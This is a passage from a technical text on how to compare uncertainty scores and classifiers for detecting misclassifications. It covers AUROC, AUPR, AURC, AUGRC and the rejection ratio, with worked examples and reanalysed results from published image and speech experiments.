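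Malinin and colleagues repeated the claim that AUROC overestimates performance when negatives are common, and they rejected AUPR because it depends on the error rate. Yet they chose the rejection ratio, which is AUROC on a different scale.

McDermott and colleagues are right about the areas under the two curves. If two scores come from one classifier on one test set, the error rate is the same for both, so the rarity of mistakes can't give either score an advantage. The choice of area often doesn't matter. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one score's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. At equal recall, both scores catch the same number of mistakes, so the one with fewer false positives has the higher precision. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* states the same equivalence and calls such dominance the only objective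 ranking of ROC curves.

The two areas can rank two scores differently only when the scores' curves cross. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that AUPR then favours the score that does better at low false positive rates. Suppose a second score puts the three mistakes in the example at ranks 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 3 and 6. Its AUROC is higher (0.86 against 0.81), but its AUPR-Error is lower (0.64 against 0.72). The first score is better for someone who can check only one prediction, because the prediction it ranks first is a mistake. If they can check four, the second score is better because it finds all three mistakes, while the first finds two.

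The older argument is still useful as advice about reading graphs. People do assume that most flags will be real mistakes when a ROC curve runs close to the top left corner, but they can only check this by looking at precision.

### Choosing a threshold from the curves

The ROC curve is the one to use when it is known how much worse a missed mistake is than a needless check. If a missed mistake is $c$ times as bad, the total loss at any threshold is $c \cdot FN + FP$. With $c = 5$, the row of the ten-prediction table with six flags has the lowest loss, 3, because it has no missed mistakes and three needless checks. With $c = 1.5$, three flags give the lowest loss, 2.5. In general, flagging more predictions lowers the loss as long as the slope of the ROC curve is greater than $(1-e)/(ce)$. When mistakes are rarer, the curve has to be steeper to justify another flag.

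The precision-recall curve is more useful for planning work, because one divided by the precision is the average number of checks per mistake found. In Gogulapati's test, this is 2.3 checks at 1,000 flags and 7.1 at 5,000. These averages understate the work needed to find each additional mistake as the list grows. Checking the last 4,000 flags finds only 273 more mistakes, or one in about 15 checks, which is the more relevant figure for deciding whether to extend the list.

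A precision-recall curve holds only for the error rate of the test set. If the inputs in use are easier or harder, the curve can be far off. With a ROC curve and an estimate of the new error rate, a user can work out the new precision from the formula above. In Gogulapati's case, halving the error rate to 3.54% would lower the precision at the first threshold from 0.43 to 0.26, so finding each mistake would take nearly four checks instead of 2.3. This assumes that the true and false positive rates stay the same, which is reasonable if only the proportion of hard inputs changes and wrong and right predictions otherwise look as they did in the test, but not if the inputs are of a new kind.

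## Using one uncertainty score for many methods

Papers that compare uncertainty methods often compute predictive entropy for all of them and compare the AUROCs or AUPRs. One good reason is that every classifier with softmax probabilities has an entropy, whereas mutual information needs several sets of probabilities and differential entropy needs a Dirichlet distribution. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) tabulates four scores for seven methods, and only MSP has a value for all seven.

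A shared score also stops researchers from picking whichever score makes their own method look best. Suppose four scores are equally good, and chance moves the measured AUROC of each by about 0.005, independently of the others. The highest of the four measurements will then exceed the true value by about 0.005 on average. Real scores are correlated, so the bias is smaller, but a researcher who tries four scores on a new method and one on the baseline still gives the new method an advantage.

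A shared score can suit one method's probabilities better than another's. It also ignores any extra output that a method provides, such as the disagreement between ensemble members.

### How the score changes the gap between methods

Results that Malinin and Gales published in 2018 show how large the first problem is. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and used it both with dropout off and by averaging several passes with dropout on. They also trained a Prior Network, their name for the Dirichlet network described earlier, with CIFAR-100 images as its unfamiliar inputs. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC and then the AUPR-Error.

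| Method | Error rate | MSP | Entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 8.0% | 0.924 / 0.487 | 0.923 / 0.471 | – | – |
| Dropout | 8.0% | 0.925 / 0.484 | 0.920 / 0.455 | 0.904 / 0.376 | – |
| Prior Network | 8.5% | 0.922 / 0.527 | 0.921 / 0.510 | 0.921 / 0.510 | 0.909 / 0.455 |

In AUPR-Error, dropout scores 0.003 lower than the plain network with MSP and 0.016 lower with entropy. The two networks have the same error rate, so a difference in accuracy can't explain either gap. In AUROC, dropout scores 0.001 higher with MSP and 0.003 lower with entropy. The differences are small, but reporting only entropy would suggest that dropout makes detection slightly worse, while reporting only MSP would suggest that it has practically no effect.

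The same shift appears on the other two data sets, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table shows dropout's result minus the plain network's.

| Data set | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, entropy | AUPR-Error, MSP | AUPR-Error, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.008 | −0.014 | +0.064 | +0.040 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.001 | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.016 |
| SVHN | +0.019 | +0.004 | −0.013 | −0.033 |

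Switching from MSP to entropy hurts dropout relative to the plain network in all six comparisons. The MNIST figures are noisy, since an error rate of 0.4% on 15,000 images means only about 60 mistakes. On SVHN, dropout seems to improve the AUROC substantially with MSP, from 0.901 to 0.920, but most of that improvement disappears with entropy because the plain network already reaches 0.918.

With MSP as the score, the Prior Network has the highest AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10 and the lowest AUROC. Its higher error rate raises its AUPR-Error, but with the ROC curve held fixed, a rise from 8.0% to 8.5% can add at most about 0.017, less than half of its lead over the plain network. The rest of the lead, together with the low AUROC, suggests that the Prior Network ranks mistakes better near the top of the list and worse further down.

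A year later, Malinin and colleagues reported AUPR-Error for ensembles of 100 VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The single-network figures are averages over three networks.

| Data set | Model | Error rate | MSP | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single | 8.0% | 0.482 | 0.470 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 6.2% | 0.439 | 0.411 | 0.368 |
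| CIFAR-100 | Single | 30.4% | 0.698 | 0.694 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 26.3% | 0.672 | 0.640 | 0.576 |
| TinyImageNet | Single | 41.8% | 0.779 | 0.783 | – |
| TinyImageNet | Ensemble | 36.6% | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.718 |

On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's AUPR-Error is 0.026 lower than the single network's with MSP and 0.054 lower with entropy. Part of the gap comes from the ensemble's lower error rate, which reduces AUPR-Error even if the ranking is equally good. But each model's predictions and mistakes are the same with both scores, so the increase in the gap comes from the score alone. Switching from MSP to entropy lowers AUPR-Error by 0.032 for the ensemble and by only 0.004 for the single network.

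With the ROC curve held fixed, a fall in the error rate from 30.4% to 26.3% can lower AUPR-Error by at most 0.050. The gap with MSP is well within that limit, and the prediction rejection ratio, which Malinin and colleagues computed with MSP, is higher for the ensemble (0.750) than for a single network (0.725). The gap with entropy is slightly over the limit. The ensemble therefore appears to rank its mistakes better than a single network does when the score is MSP, but worse, over at least part of the curve, when it is entropy. The excess over the limit is too small to be sure of the second result.

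Malinin and Gales attribute MSP's advantage to its direct relation to the predicted class, whereas the other scores reflect the whole distribution. This doesn't explain why using entropy instead of MSP hurts ensembles more than single networks. One possible reason, which neither paper tested, is that averaging can add entropy without changing the MSP. Suppose nine networks each give 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to a different one of the nine other classes. Each has an entropy of 0.33 nats. The average still gives 0.9 to "cat", but its entropy is 0.54 because the remaining 0.1 is spread over nine classes. Entropy therefore ranks this prediction as more doubtful than one where all nine networks agree on 0.85 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog", which has an entropy of 0.42. If disagreement about the runner-up has little to do with whether "cat" is right, it adds noise to the ranking.

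The choice of shared score can also change which method does better. Malinin and colleagues trained some single networks to imitate only an ensemble's averaged probabilities and others to imitate the whole distribution of its members' outputs. On TinyImageNet, imitating the whole distribution did better with MSP (0.770 against 0.766) and worse with entropy (0.764 against 0.773). The order also reversed on CIFAR-100. These differences are within the variation between training runs, so neither method is clearly better. But if the paper had reported results for only one score, readers could not have seen that the order depended on that choice.

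### What a shared score leaves out

Losing a method's extra outputs matters less than one might expect when the task is to find mistakes. In the 2018 table, differential entropy is the Prior Network's worst score, and mutual information is much worse than entropy for dropout. Nandy and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer methods. For their deep ensemble and all three of their Prior Networks, MSP had the highest AUROC on each of three image sets. On CIFAR-100, for example, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.870 with MSP and 0.834 with mutual information.

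The extra outputs were mostly meant for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and even for that task a specialised score may not transfer between methods. Earlier Prior Networks learned to output a flat Dirichlet for unfamiliar inputs, which has a high differential entropy. Nandy and colleagues instead trained one to output parameters below 1 for these inputs, which concentrates the Dirichlet at the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability. With three classes, $\alpha = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ has a differential entropy of −13.0, far below the −2.3 of $\alpha = (10, 10, 10)$.

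For this network, high differential entropy no longer means that the input is unfamiliar. When the task was to tell CIFAR-10 images from TinyImageNet ones, the network's AUROC was 0.990 with MSP and 0.060 with differential entropy. An older Prior Network's AUROC was 0.977 with differential entropy. Anyone who used only differential entropy to compare the two would conclude that the new network had failed, although reversing the score's sign would turn 0.060 into 0.940. On misclassification detection, the new network's AUROC was 0.926 with MSP and 0.662 with differential entropy, and reversing the sign would lower the second figure.

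Evidential networks provide a more recent example. An evidential network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class, and these amounts define a Dirichlet with parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. Its own uncertainty score is the vacuity:

$$u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0} = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}$$

Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and falls as evidence accumulates. It is 1 for $\alpha = (1, 1)$ and 0.01 for $\alpha = (100, 100)$, whereas entropy is the same for both. But vacuity does not depend on which classes the evidence supports. The parameters (31, 1, 1) and (11, 11, 11) both have a vacuity of 0.09, although the first set describes a confident prediction and the second a three-way tie. Their entropies are 0.27 and 1.10.

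Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, compared the two scores on Google Speech Commands, a set of short recordings of 30 spoken words. They trained one network design in nine ways, with five runs each. For each run and score, they looked for the threshold that accepted the most recordings while keeping at least 99.9% of the accepted predictions correct. They reported the share of all recordings that the network both accepted and classified correctly. The table shows four of the nine variants. The penalty listed in the table discourages evidence for wrong classes during training.

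| Training | Accuracy on all recordings | Accepted and correct, entropy | Accepted and correct, vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.2% | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax with penalty | 96.8% | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Evidential with penalty | 96.9% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Evidential without penalty | 96.7% | 75.6% | 47.1% |

The standard evidential network (with the penalty) beats the softmax network by almost 20 percentage points when vacuity is the shared score, but loses by 7 points when entropy is. The softmax network also leads by 7 points when each method uses its better score, so entropy was the fairer shared score in this experiment.

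The formulas explain much of the table. For the softmax network, Hayta and colleagues took $e^{z_k}$ as the evidence for class $k$. Its vacuity then depends only on $\sum_k e^{z_k}$, so it ranks inputs exactly as energy does, and energy was a poor detector of mistakes in the earlier comparisons too. For the evidential network, suppose the penalty works perfectly on some input and all the evidence, $e$, supports the predicted class. Then

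$$1 - p_{\max} = \frac{K - 1}{K + e} = \frac{K-1}{K}\, u$$

so vacuity and MSP rank such inputs identically, and so does entropy, because all the probabilities depend only on $e$. This is probably why the two scores give the same 81.6%. It also means that vacuity works well here only to the extent that it carries the same information as the class probabilities.

The exact figures call for some caution, partly because Hayta and colleagues chose each threshold using the test labels, which a user wouldn't have. A target of 99.9% allows only one mistake per thousand accepted recordings, so a few confident mistakes can move the threshold a lot. Two standard deviations across the five runs was 5.8 points for the evidential network with entropy and 17.1 for the softmax network with vacuity. The experiments also covered only one data set, without any distribution shift.

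### Which network makes the prediction

The user of an ensemble must also choose whether to act on the averaged prediction or on that of a single member, and the two are not always wrong on the same inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues tested whether the best uncertainty score depends on this choice. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet and compared three ways of predicting: always using the first network, averaging the predictions of all ten, and drawing one network at random for each input.

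Their scores come from the cross-entropy framework described earlier, in which the other members stand in for the unknown true probabilities. One score is the first network's average divergence from the members:

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_k p_k^{(1)} \log \frac{p_k^{(1)}}{p_k^{(m)}}$$

Suppose the first of two networks outputs (0.9, 0.1). The entropy of that output is 0.325 nats, whatever the second network outputs. The divergence score is 0 if the second network gives the same output and 0.88 if it outputs (0.1, 0.9). Another score is the average cross-entropy between pairs of ensemble members, which equals the entropy of the averaged prediction plus the average divergence of that prediction from each member's prediction.

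The table shows the accuracy on accepted inputs, averaged over all four data sets, as coverage goes from 50% to 100%. The last column gives the accuracy without rejection.

| Prediction by | First network's entropy | Entropy of the average | Mutual information | First network's divergence | Pairwise cross-entropy | No rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 87.50% | 88.12% | 88.12% | 88.23% | 88.22% | 79.67% |
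| Average of ten | 89.20% | 90.23% | 90.07% | 89.17% | 90.30% | 83.02% |
| Random member | 87.61% | 88.79% | 88.75% | 87.73% | 88.90% | 80.53% |

The first network's divergence is among the best scores for that network's own predictions but the worst in the table for the averaged predictions. The AUROCs for misclassification detection followed the same pattern. Divergence was best for the first network, and pairwise cross-entropy was best for the other two ways of predicting. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that the score should match the model making the predictions, and they found similar results with two other network designs.

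These results are fairly reassuring about entropy for someone who acts on the ensemble's averaged prediction. Entropy is only 0.07 percentage points behind the best score tested, a gap close to the variation between runs. The experiments covered only scores based on entropy and cross-entropy, so they don't show whether MSP would have done better.

The first row has limited practical use because every score that beats the first network's own entropy requires running the other nine networks. Anyone who runs all ten can use their averaged prediction, which is more accurate even without rejection. But the row does show how a comparison can become unfair. If a paper labels predictions by one network's mistakes and scores them with the whole ensemble's entropy, the gain of 0.62 points over the network's own entropy comes from nine extra networks that the baseline doesn't use.

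### Temperature changes the ranking, even with MSP

Using the same formula for every method doesn't put their probabilities on the same scale. One training method may produce larger logits than another, and so sharper probabilities, without changing which class is on top. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ adjusts this. In terms of the original probabilities, the new ones are

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

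Changing the temperature can change the ranking by MSP when there are three or more classes, as the example in the discussion of calibration showed, although papers commonly state that the ranking stays the same. Only the predicted class and the accuracy are sure to stay the same.

Suppose a six-class network assigns one input a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes and almost zero for the others. It assigns another input 0.45 for one class and 0.11 for each of the other five. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. The first input's MSP stays at 0.5, but the second's rises from 0.45 to 0.2025/(0.2025 + 5 × 0.0121) = 0.77.

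| Temperature | MSP, tie | MSP, scattered | Entropy, tie | Entropy, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

At a temperature of 1, MSP and entropy both rank the tie as the safer prediction, and at 1/3 both rank it as the riskier one. The MSP ranking reverses at about 0.88 and the entropy ranking at about 0.43, so the two scores disagree between these temperatures. The ranking by logit margin is the same at every temperature because the temperature divides every margin by the same number.

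Comparing methods at a temperature of 1 can penalize a method for the scale of its logits, which is easy to fix. For the two ImageNet networks that Cattelan and Silva examined closely, tuning the temperature closed nearly all of the gap between them in normalized AURC with MSP as the score, so most of that gap came from using the same untuned score for both.

### Reporting a grid of methods and scores

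The remedy is to compute every available score for every method and publish the whole grid, leaving a cell blank where a method has no such score. The researcher then chooses one score per method on validation data, meaning labelled examples kept apart from both the training and the test set. The test result for that score is the one to use when comparing methods. The choice should follow the same rules for everyone:

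1. State which model makes each method's predictions, and label the predictions by that model's mistakes.
2. Fix the list of scores and temperatures in advance, and try all of them on every method that supports them.
3. For each method, pick the score and temperature with the best validation result on the measure that the paper will report.
4. Apply that choice to the test set once, and print the other cells next to it.

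Training data is unsuitable for the third step because a network makes unusually few mistakes on the examples it learned from. Choosing the score on the test set would bring back the bias of picking the best of several noisy results. If the validation set is too small to show which of two scores is better, readers can still see from the full grid how much the choice mattered.

The TinyImageNet results of Malinin and colleagues show how choosing a score separately for each model can change a comparison. If the best score for each model had been the same on the validation and test data, the single network would have used entropy (0.783) and the ensemble MSP (0.765). The gap would then be 0.018, compared with 0.014 if both use MSP and 0.035 if both use entropy. On CIFAR-100, both models would have used MSP, and the gap would be 0.026.

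Within a row of the grid, the classifier and its mistakes stay the same, so any difference comes from the score or its temperature. Classifiers in different rows usually make different mistakes at different rates, and choosing a better score for each doesn't remove that difference.

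## Comparing classifiers that make different mistakes

Two classifiers rarely get exactly the same test images wrong, and each one's AUROC depends on which images it gets wrong. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argued in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that AUROCs and AUPRs therefore can't be compared across classifiers. If they are right, many published tables of uncertainty methods don't support the conclusions that readers draw from them, because methods such as dropout and ensembles change the predictions as well as the uncertainty scores.

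### Two classifiers, two detection tasks

A classifier's predictions determine which images count as mistakes, so changing the classifier changes the detection problem. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that AUROCs from two classifiers measure performance on different problems. They don't object to using AUROC to compare scores on one classifier, or for most out-of-distribution detection, where the labels record where each input came from and are the same for every model. Adversarial attacks are an exception because the attacker tailors the altered inputs to each model.

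The ten predictions used earlier to draw the curves show how badly the comparison can go wrong. The first classifier is wrong on the images with the highest, third-highest and sixth-highest entropy. Suppose a second classifier gives each image the same entropy as the first does and makes the same predictions, except that it gets the highest-entropy image right.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
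|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the mistakes by entropy | 1, 3, 6 | 3, 6 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| AUROC | 17/21 = 0.81 | 10/16 = 0.625 |
| Average precision for errors | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The second classifier is more accurate, yet both areas fall sharply. Some of the fall in average precision comes from the lower error rate, which also lowers the chance level from 0.30 to 0.20. The error rate can't explain the fall in AUROC, which comes entirely from the image whose label changed. The other nine images form 14 pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, and both classifiers order 10 of these correctly. The image whose label changed has the highest entropy. The first classifier gets it wrong, which adds 7 correctly ordered pairs, one with each right prediction. The second gets it right, which adds 2 incorrectly ordered pairs, one with each mistake.

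Nobody would be worse off using the second classifier. If the user flags at least one image, the highest-entropy image goes to a person with either classifier, and the accepted predictions are identical. If the user flags nothing, the second classifier makes two mistakes and the first makes three.

One way to compare only the scores is to leave out every image that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong, so that the labels are the same for both. Here this removes one image and gives each classifier an AUROC of 10/14, or 0.71. The AUROCs should be equal because the classifiers' scores are identical. But this comparison ignores the images that only one classifier gets right, so it can't show which classifier to deploy.

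### An experiment that rewarded extra mistakes

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) had made a similar point with a real network in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and then edited its results. In each edited version, they changed the $m$ least confident correct predictions to wrong ones without changing any confidence scores. The table gives AUROC and AUPR-Error as fractions and AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, in percent.

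| Extra mistakes | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR-Error | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.524 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.728 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.916 | 0.605 |

Adding 300 mistakes more than doubles AUPR-Error, although the edited network is not more accurate than the original on its accepted predictions at any threshold. Only AURC, for which lower is better, gets worse when the network makes more mistakes. Ding and colleagues warn that AUROC and AUPR therefore encourage researchers to design uncertainty methods that reduce accuracy.

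Some of the AUROCs in the table are slightly too high. The original network made 470 mistakes, so turning a correct prediction into a mistake can remove at most 470 incorrectly ordered pairs. With 100 extra mistakes, this limits the AUROC to about 0.956, just below the published 0.958. Computing the AUROC from a limited set of thresholds could explain the difference. The AUROC still rises, because the edits add no incorrectly ordered pairs and increase the total number of pairs.

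### The reply from 523 ImageNet classifiers

In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) test 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers with MSP as the score. They defend AUROC and make three arguments against the DenseNet experiment.

They first argue that the experiment is unrealistic, because a network that changed its prediction for an image would almost certainly change its confidence too. Keeping the MSP exactly the same would require a very precise change in the logits. The objection is correct, and it also applies to the ten-image example.

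Their second argument is that the higher AUROC reflects a real improvement, but the original network already offers the benefit they describe. If someone keeps turning low-confidence correct predictions into mistakes, every remaining correct prediction eventually has a higher confidence than every mistake. AUROC is then 1, and a user can pick a threshold above which the edited network is never wrong. The original network makes the same predictions above that threshold, so it is never wrong there either, and it makes fewer mistakes below it.

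The third argument is empirical and much stronger. Across the 523 classifiers, the Spearman correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03. This correlation compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, so the more accurate classifiers had neither higher nor lower AUROCs overall. If low accuracy strongly raised AUROC in practice, the correlation should be clearly negative. The classifier with the highest AUROC also had the fourth-highest accuracy.

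This result answers the worry that less accurate classifiers systematically get higher AUROCs, but it doesn't make the AUROCs of two particular classifiers comparable. A correlation can be near zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out, and Galil and colleagues found such effects within families of similar networks.

| Family | Classifiers | Correlation of AUROC with accuracy |
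|---|---|---|
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 15 | −0.70 |

ViT and XCiT are both transformers, and a "distilled" network is one that learned to imitate another. In the EfficientNet-V2 family, the more accurate networks tend to have lower AUROCs. They may be worse at ranking their mistakes, or they may have stopped making the mistakes that were easy to detect. Neither AUROC nor a correlation across all 523 classifiers can distinguish these explanations.

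### Judging the classifier and its score together

Researchers can at least make the problem visible by reporting accuracy next to AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues object that readers must then decide how to weigh the two numbers when one method has better accuracy and another has better AUROC. They recommend a single measure of how many mistakes the whole system fails to catch.

An early attempt was the accuracy-confidence curve, which plots the accuracy of the predictions whose MSP is above a threshold. Ashukha and colleagues point out that this curve depends too much on the scale of the probabilities. At a threshold of 0.9, a network with sharper probabilities accepts more predictions than another network, so their accuracies are measured on different shares of the test set. The accuracy-rejection curve, which they trace to a 2009 paper by Nadeem and colleagues, instead compares classifiers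 at the same share of rejected inputs. For example, it shows how accurate each classifier is after rejecting its least certain 20% of predictions.

The risk-coverage curve has the same content turned around, since it plots selective risk against coverage. AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage:

$$AURC = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{mistakes among the } k \text{ least uncertain predictions}}{k}$$

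The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is one minus this value if both areas use the same averaging. The table gives the values for the ten images, along with the accepted mistakes as a share of all ten images. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this share the generalized risk.

| Accepted predictions | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
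|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, first classifier | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Selective risk, second classifier | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Generalized risk, first classifier | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Generalized risk, second classifier | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The classifiers differ only when the system accepts everything. The second classifier is better, and it also has the better AURC, at 0.118 compared with 0.128 for the first (lower is better).

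When two classifiers have the same accuracy, AURC and AUROC usually rank them the same way. Ding and colleagues proved that, in this case, one classifier's ROC curve is never below the other's if and only if its risk-coverage curve is never above the other's. This is because, at a fixed error rate, the ROC points for a given number of flags lie on a straight line that slopes downwards. The line meets the higher ROC curve further up and to the left, so the same number of flags catches more mistakes and leaves fewer among the unflagged predictions.

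A low AURC can come from an accurate classifier or a good score, and AURC doesn't show which. Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy. It subtracts the AURC that the same predictions would have if the score ranked every mistake as more uncertain than every correct prediction. For the ten images, this perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.065 for the first classifier, which makes three mistakes, and 0.031 for the second, which makes two. The excess is therefore 0.063 for the first classifier and 0.087 for the second, which misleadingly ranks the first ahead again.

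Excess AURC doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy either. Galil and colleagues compare two classifiers that each give the same confidence to every prediction, one with an accuracy of 20% and the other with 80%. Neither classifier's confidence separates its mistakes from its correct predictions, but their excess AURCs are 0.318 and 0.178.

### AUGRC and its link to AUROC

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, and it can be computed exactly from AUROC and the error rate. Traub and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for AURC.

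Pick two test inputs at random, and use the uncertainty score of the first as the threshold. This makes every level of coverage equally likely, so AUGRC is the chance that the system accepts the second input and gets it wrong. With an error rate of $e$, this can happen in two ways:

- Both inputs are mistakes, which has a probability of $e^2$. The second is the less uncertain of the two half the time, which contributes $e^2/2$.
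- The first is right and the second is wrong, which has a probability of $e(1-e)$. The mistake has the lower uncertainty with probability $1 - AUROC$.

Adding these gives

$$AUGRC = (1 - AUROC)\, e\,(1-e) + \frac{e^2}{2}$$

This is (4/21) × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.085 for the first classifier and 0.375 × 0.16 + 0.020 = 0.080 for the second. The exact values require joining the points of the curve with straight lines, starting from zero coverage. Joining them this way is valid for the same reason as on the ROC graph. Averaging the ten values in the table would give 0.100 and 0.090 instead.

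Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that, of two random inputs, either both are misclassified or one is misclassified with higher confidence than the other, which is classified correctly. By their own formula, that probability is twice the AUGRC. For a classifier with error rate $e$, the formula gives an AUGRC of $e^2/2$ when the confidence score is perfect, $e/2$ when it is random, and never more than 1/2.

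The first term comes from imperfect ranking, and the second remains even when the ranking is perfect. Raising either AUROC or accuracy while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC. The formula also shows how far AUROC can fall before it cancels a gain in accuracy. When accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, AUGRC stays at 0.085 if AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.59. The second classifier's AUROC of 0.625 is above 0.59, so it has the lower AUGRC.

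In the next table, a second classifier corrects a different one of the three mistakes, and all the entropies stay the same.

| Corrected mistake | AUROC | Average precision | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.085 |
| Highest entropy | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.118 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| Third-highest entropy | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.095 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
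| Sixth-highest entropy | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.030 |

Accuracy rises to 80% in each case. AUROC falls when the classifier corrects one of the two less confident mistakes and rises when it corrects the most confident one. If more accurate networks correct both kinds of mistake, the effects can cancel out, which would fit the correlation of 0.03. AURC and AUGRC improve in every row, and they improve most when the classifier corrects the most confident mistake.

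### Why the prediction rejection ratio doesn't solve the problem

Malinin and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio, a rescaled AUROC (2 AUROC − 1), instead of AUPR-Error. They describe it as independent of classification performance and therefore suitable for comparing models with different error rates.

The area under the rejection curve is AUGRC, because an expert corrects the flagged predictions and the curve plots the remaining errors, which are the accepted mistakes, as a share of all inputs. The ratio measures how far the score moves this area from its random value, $e/2$, towards its perfect value, $e^2/2$.

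Galil and colleagues note that psychologists have long used the same quantity, called Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, to measure how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right.

For single CIFAR-10 networks, the published ratio implies an AUROC of 92.3%. This is consistent with the 92.4% that Malinin and Gales reported a year earlier for a network of the same type and error rate.

Unlike AUPR, the ratio doesn't depend directly on the error rate, but it has the same problem as AUROC when classifiers make different mistakes. On the ten images it falls from 0.62 to 0.25, even though the second classifier is better. Not depending on the error rate would be enough to compare classifiers only if their mistakes were equally easy to detect.

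We can reanalyse these results using the formula for AUGRC. The table combines the published error rates and ratios. Except for the ensembles, these are averages over three training runs, so the AUGRCs calculated from them are approximate.

| Data set | Model | Error rate | Rejection ratio | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 8.0% | 0.846 | 0.923 | 0.0089 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 6.2% | 0.868 | 0.934 | 0.0058 |
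| CIFAR-10 | Prior Network | 7.5% | 0.820 | 0.910 | 0.0091 |
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 30.4% | 0.725 | 0.863 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 26.3% | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prior Network | 28.0% | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.076 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble lets through about a third fewer mistakes than a single network, averaged over all levels of coverage, although its AUPR-Error is lower. The Prior Network is more accurate than the single network on both data sets, but its poorer ranking gives it a worse rejection ratio and cancels the gain in accuracy. As a result, the two networks have about the same AUGRC, with differences within the variation between runs.

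### Objections to AURC

Galil and colleagues oppose AURC because it depends heavily on accuracy. They imagine two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts only on B's predictions with a confidence of 0.6 never loses money on a wrong prediction. An investor using A can't tell which 5% of its predictions are wrong, because they all have the same confidence.

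Model A has an AUROC of 0.5 and model B has an AUROC of 1, but A has the better AURC, 0.05. Galil and colleagues give 0.12 for B's AURC, but accepting the tied predictions in random order gives 0.23. A also has the better AUGRC, 0.025 against 0.18.

They also give a real example with ImageNet. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and a better AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But its selective accuracy does not exceed 95% at any coverage, while the transformer's stays above 95% at all coverages below 50%. Someone who needs 95% accuracy could therefore use only the transformer, despite its worse AURC.

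Both examples are good arguments against relying on any average over all coverages when the requirements are known, but they don't show that AUROC should replace it. An investor who has to act on most shares would do badly with model B, which is wrong 60% of the time overall, and AUROC doesn't reflect this. Galil and colleagues accept that the measure should depend on the task. When the required accuracy is fixed, they recommend comparing classifiers by the largest coverage at which each one meets it. For 99% accuracy, that coverage is 0% for model A and 40% for model B.

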